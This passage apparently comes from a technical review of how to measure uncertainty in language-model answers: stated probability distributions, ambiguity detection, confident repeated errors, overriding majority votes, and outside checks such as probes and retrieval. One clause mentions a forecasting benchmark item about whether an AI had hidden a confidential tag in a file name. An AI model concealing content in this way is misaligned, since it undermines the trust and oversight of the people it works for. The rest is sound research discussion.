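A model can also state a probability for each answer. In *Task-Awareness*, Tomov and colleagues treat each response as a complete probability distribution and use the KL divergence as the loss. The Bayes-optimal prediction is then the average of the stated distributions, and the Bayes risk is

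H(average distribution) − average of H(each distribution).

This can separate the two Beatles questions. Suppose all 20 responses to the first question give each name 25%. The average distribution and each response both have an entropy of 1.39, so the risk is 0. Now suppose each response to the second question gives 100% to one name, and each name comes up five times. The average distribution is the same, but each response has an entropy of 0, so the risk is 1.39.

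The method fails if every response reports the same uncertainty. On the question about the oldest Beatle, a model that can't identify him could give each name 25% in every response. The risk would again be 0, because the percentages don't vary between responses. The prompt also has to specify what the percentages mean, since 25% can mean "a quarter of the right answers" or "a one-in-four chance of being right". If they are defined as the chance that each name is an acceptable answer, the model should give all four names 100% on the first question and 25% on the second.

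Tomov and colleagues tested the averaged distributions on the MAQA questions with Wikipedia frequencies. For all four models, averaging gave a KL divergence 19% to 28% lower than beam search did. But the divergences were still between 5.0 and 10.4, far above the 1.39 for an even guess among four answers. The KL divergence is infinite if a distribution gives a right answer no probability, so software has to replace the zero with a small number, and these figures depend heavily on which number it uses. Averaging probably helped partly by filling in answers that single responses had left out.

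Bayes risk had a PRR between 0.57 and 0.75 in this test, and semantic entropy did nearly as well, at 0.47 to 0.70. Semantic entropy had been close to chance on MAQA\* when the models gave one answer at a time. The improvement therefore seems to come more from asking the models for the whole distribution than from the risk formula.

Nobody can check most stated probabilities exactly, because a real question has no known true distribution. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, avoid this problem by using artificial cases, such as a short description of a research paper whose chance of acceptance is 86% by construction. They gave 16 models 25 examples with known outcomes and compared the probabilities the models reported with the exact ones. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest on paper acceptance, while Sonnet 5.5 came closest on loan defaults and on whether an AI had hidden a confidential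 tag in a file name. The task is yes-or-no forecasting from worked examples, so the results show little about how well a model can divide probability among the right answers to a factual question.

### Detecting ambiguity first

A system that recognized an ambiguous question could ask the user what they meant before counting votes. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue that a system can recognize ambiguity without generating any answers. Their method has a language model list the possible readings of a question, merges the readings that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of those that remain. For "When did the series The Office end?", the readings could include the British and the American versions.

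Earlier methods also generated an answer to the question under each reading and compared the answers. This comparison can miss an ambiguity, because a model that has information only about the American series may give the same year for both versions. It can also make a clear question look ambiguous, because two wordings of the same reading can produce different answers.

Across three benchmarks, leaving out the answers raised the average AUROC for detecting ambiguity from 0.609 to 0.633 and reduced output tokens by a factor of 4 to 26. An AUROC of 0.633 is still not far above chance, which is 0.5. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) describes ShaQ, a method that generally separated the two kinds of question more clearly than the methods it was compared with.

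Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier to detect ambiguity. Its AUROC was 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA and about 0.62 on TriviaQA. They used its output to adjust predictions of whether an answer was wrong. With Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, this adjustment raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51, but it raised the PRR of all six of their uncertainty scores combined only from 0.56 to 0.57.

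The gains may come from something other than ambiguity. On TriviaQA, adding the classifier's output raised the PRR of one of the weaker scores from 0.20 to 0.57, but adding the reference ambiguity labels left it at 0.20. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that the classifier's probabilities contain more information than yes-or-no labels. They are probably right, but some of that information may be about errors, since the classifier uses several uncertainty scores as inputs. This would also explain why its output added so little when the error predictor already had all six scores.

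A detector this weak shouldn't determine whether a system answers. It could trigger an added sentence such as "I'm assuming you mean the American series", which does little harm if the question was clear. Asking for clarification also can't help with "Name one of the four Beatles", which has one reading and several right answers.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

If all 20 responses give the same answer, the model's true probability of giving it is above 86% with 95% confidence. This is good evidence about what the next response will be, but it doesn't establish that the answer is correct.

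In *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that the main uncertainty scores for language models are a kind of clustering, in which software groups similar items without knowing the correct labels. Semantic entropy does this explicitly, grouping responses by meaning. Statisticians can measure how tight and well separated clusters are, but a tight cluster may still correspond to nothing real. Similarly, they argue, a tight group of responses shows that the model is consistent, but a consistent model may be wrong.

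They also found that the questions rated most uncertain differ from score to score. For each score, they took the most uncertain 10% of a set of science questions. The lists from semantic entropy and from the model's judgment of its own answer shared about 15% of their questions (a Jaccard similarity of 0.08), compared with the 10% expected for two random lists.

One reply is that a score can accurately measure a model's belief even if the belief is false, so the error is in the model. That is a fair definition, but it doesn't help a user who sees a confident wrong answer. A stronger reply is that consistency can be useful without guaranteeing truth, as long as consistent answers are right often enough. On many tests they are, as with the panel of four models on MATH-500. *The Illusion of Certainty* gives this reply some theoretical support by showing that confident errors must be rare if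 questions have one right answer and the model is accurate on average.

Chen and colleagues respond that good averages come mostly from easy cases, in which the model's wrong answers vary from sample to sample. The dangerous errors are the ones the model repeats, and the filter misses those. They propose fixing the false-alarm rate at a very low level, such as flagging one right answer in a thousand, and then counting how many errors the score catches. A vote count does badly on repeated errors under this test because it gives all unanimous answers the same score, whether they are right or wrong.

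Both sides seem right about different decisions. Unanimity is a good enough filter if the designer can tolerate a few repeated errors. Otherwise, the designer needs other information, and conformal sets may not expose those errors. Chen and colleagues expect such sets to grow when a model is confidently wrong, but Azizi's sets stayed small even on SimpleQA, where most of them missed the right answer.

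### When the right answer loses the vote

When the majority answer is wrong, the right answer is sometimes among the other samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open reasoning models and drew 16 responses to each. The majority answer was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 responses was right 87.7% of the time. The sample therefore contained the right answer in 43% of the cases where the majority was wrong (confidence interval 32% to 56%). In the other 57%, no method of choosing among the sampled answers could have fixed the error.

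They then tested whether new evidence could correct the majority answer. Each method produced eight more answers, and the system replaced the majority answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one.

More reasoning by the same model rarely changed anything. New responses usually confirmed the vote when it was right, but most often failed to agree on any answer when it was wrong. This supports the reply to Chen and colleagues, at least for mathematics, because it suggests that many of these errors were unstable and a stricter threshold could have caught them. It also means that the 57% figure isn't a rate of consistent errors, since a model can miss the right answer 16 times by giving many different wrong ones.

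Having the model write programs and running them worked better. Requiring six of the eight programs to agree corrected 2.6 errors per 100 questions and introduced none. Requiring five corrected 2.8 and introduced 0.7. The majority answer was wrong on about 22 questions per 100, so the programs fixed roughly an eighth of the errors. Running a program can correct arithmetic mistakes, but a program that solves the wrong problem will give the same wrong answer every time.

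A second model helped if it was more accurate than the first. When five of eight responses agreed, more accurate second models corrected 9.0 errors per 100 questions. But the combination never clearly beat the more accurate model alone, even when that model had only eight responses. If a developer has access to a more accurate model, using it from the start is simpler.

### Does post-training make responses less varied?

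Post-training could make repeated errors more common by concentrating a model's responses on fewer answers. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 60% of its responses before post-training and in 95% afterwards. The majority answer is wrong in both cases, but the chance that all 20 samples give that answer rises from almost zero to 36%.

Chen and colleagues argue that training on people's preferences suppresses doubt in a model's answers, because people prefer answers that sound authoritative. They cite earlier work on calibration but don't measure the effect themselves. A confident tone also doesn't mean that the sampled answers agree, since a model can sound certain in every response and still name a different city each time.

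*The Illusion of Certainty* offers some indirect evidence by testing the same models before and after instruction tuning. On TriviaQA, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma 3 and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5, but rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1. A narrower distribution could explain the two falls, but the comparison doesn't report how varied the responses were, and instruction tuning changes other things, such as how the models phrase their answers.

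Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested two models trained with Spectrum tuning, which preserves a wider range of valid responses. Errors were only marginally easier to predict for these models than for the ordinary versions, which suggests that lost variety may not be the main problem. The direct test would be to sample the same questions at the same temperature before and after post-training, then compare the vote shares of the wrong answers. Until someone does this for a given model, a threshold chosen before post-training shouldn't be reused for the finished model.

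### Checks from outside the samples

Comparing models can reveal an error that one of them repeats, provided the others don't make it too. In the TriviaQA test in *The Illusion of Certainty*, disagreement among three instruction-tuned models scored 0.87, while semantic entropy within each model scored between 0.73 and 0.84. The comparison isn't exact, because the 0.87 is for errors in the three models' combined answer. Models that learned from similar text can also make the same mistake, and the panel of four models was sometimes unanimously wrong on GPQA.

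A probe of the model's internal numbers, or activations, can use information that doesn't appear in the sampled answers. The probes in the same study made their predictions before the model had written anything. On TriviaQA, the better of the two kinds of probe scored 0.79 and 0.80 for the instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models, above semantic entropy's 0.76 and 0.73. For Llama, it scored 0.73, well below semantic entropy's 0.84. Chen and colleagues favour this approach because the probe learns from questions with known answers, so it can in principle learn to recognize errors that the model makes consistently. But it may do worse on subjects missing from its training questions.

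Retrieval is the most direct check on a fact, because the evidence comes from outside the model. Chen and colleagues recommend splitting a response into separate claims and checking each one against a search engine or database, or with a proof checker for mathematical claims. They don't measure how many repeated errors this catches. A search can return pages with the same misconception the model learned, so the check works best with a source chosen for the subject, such as an official register for a date of birth.

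All these checks take extra time and computation, and a system that runs them only when votes disagree will never apply them to a unanimous error. It should also check a random sample of its unanimous answers. The error rate in that sample is an average over all its questions, so a subject where mistakes would do more harm needs its own sample.
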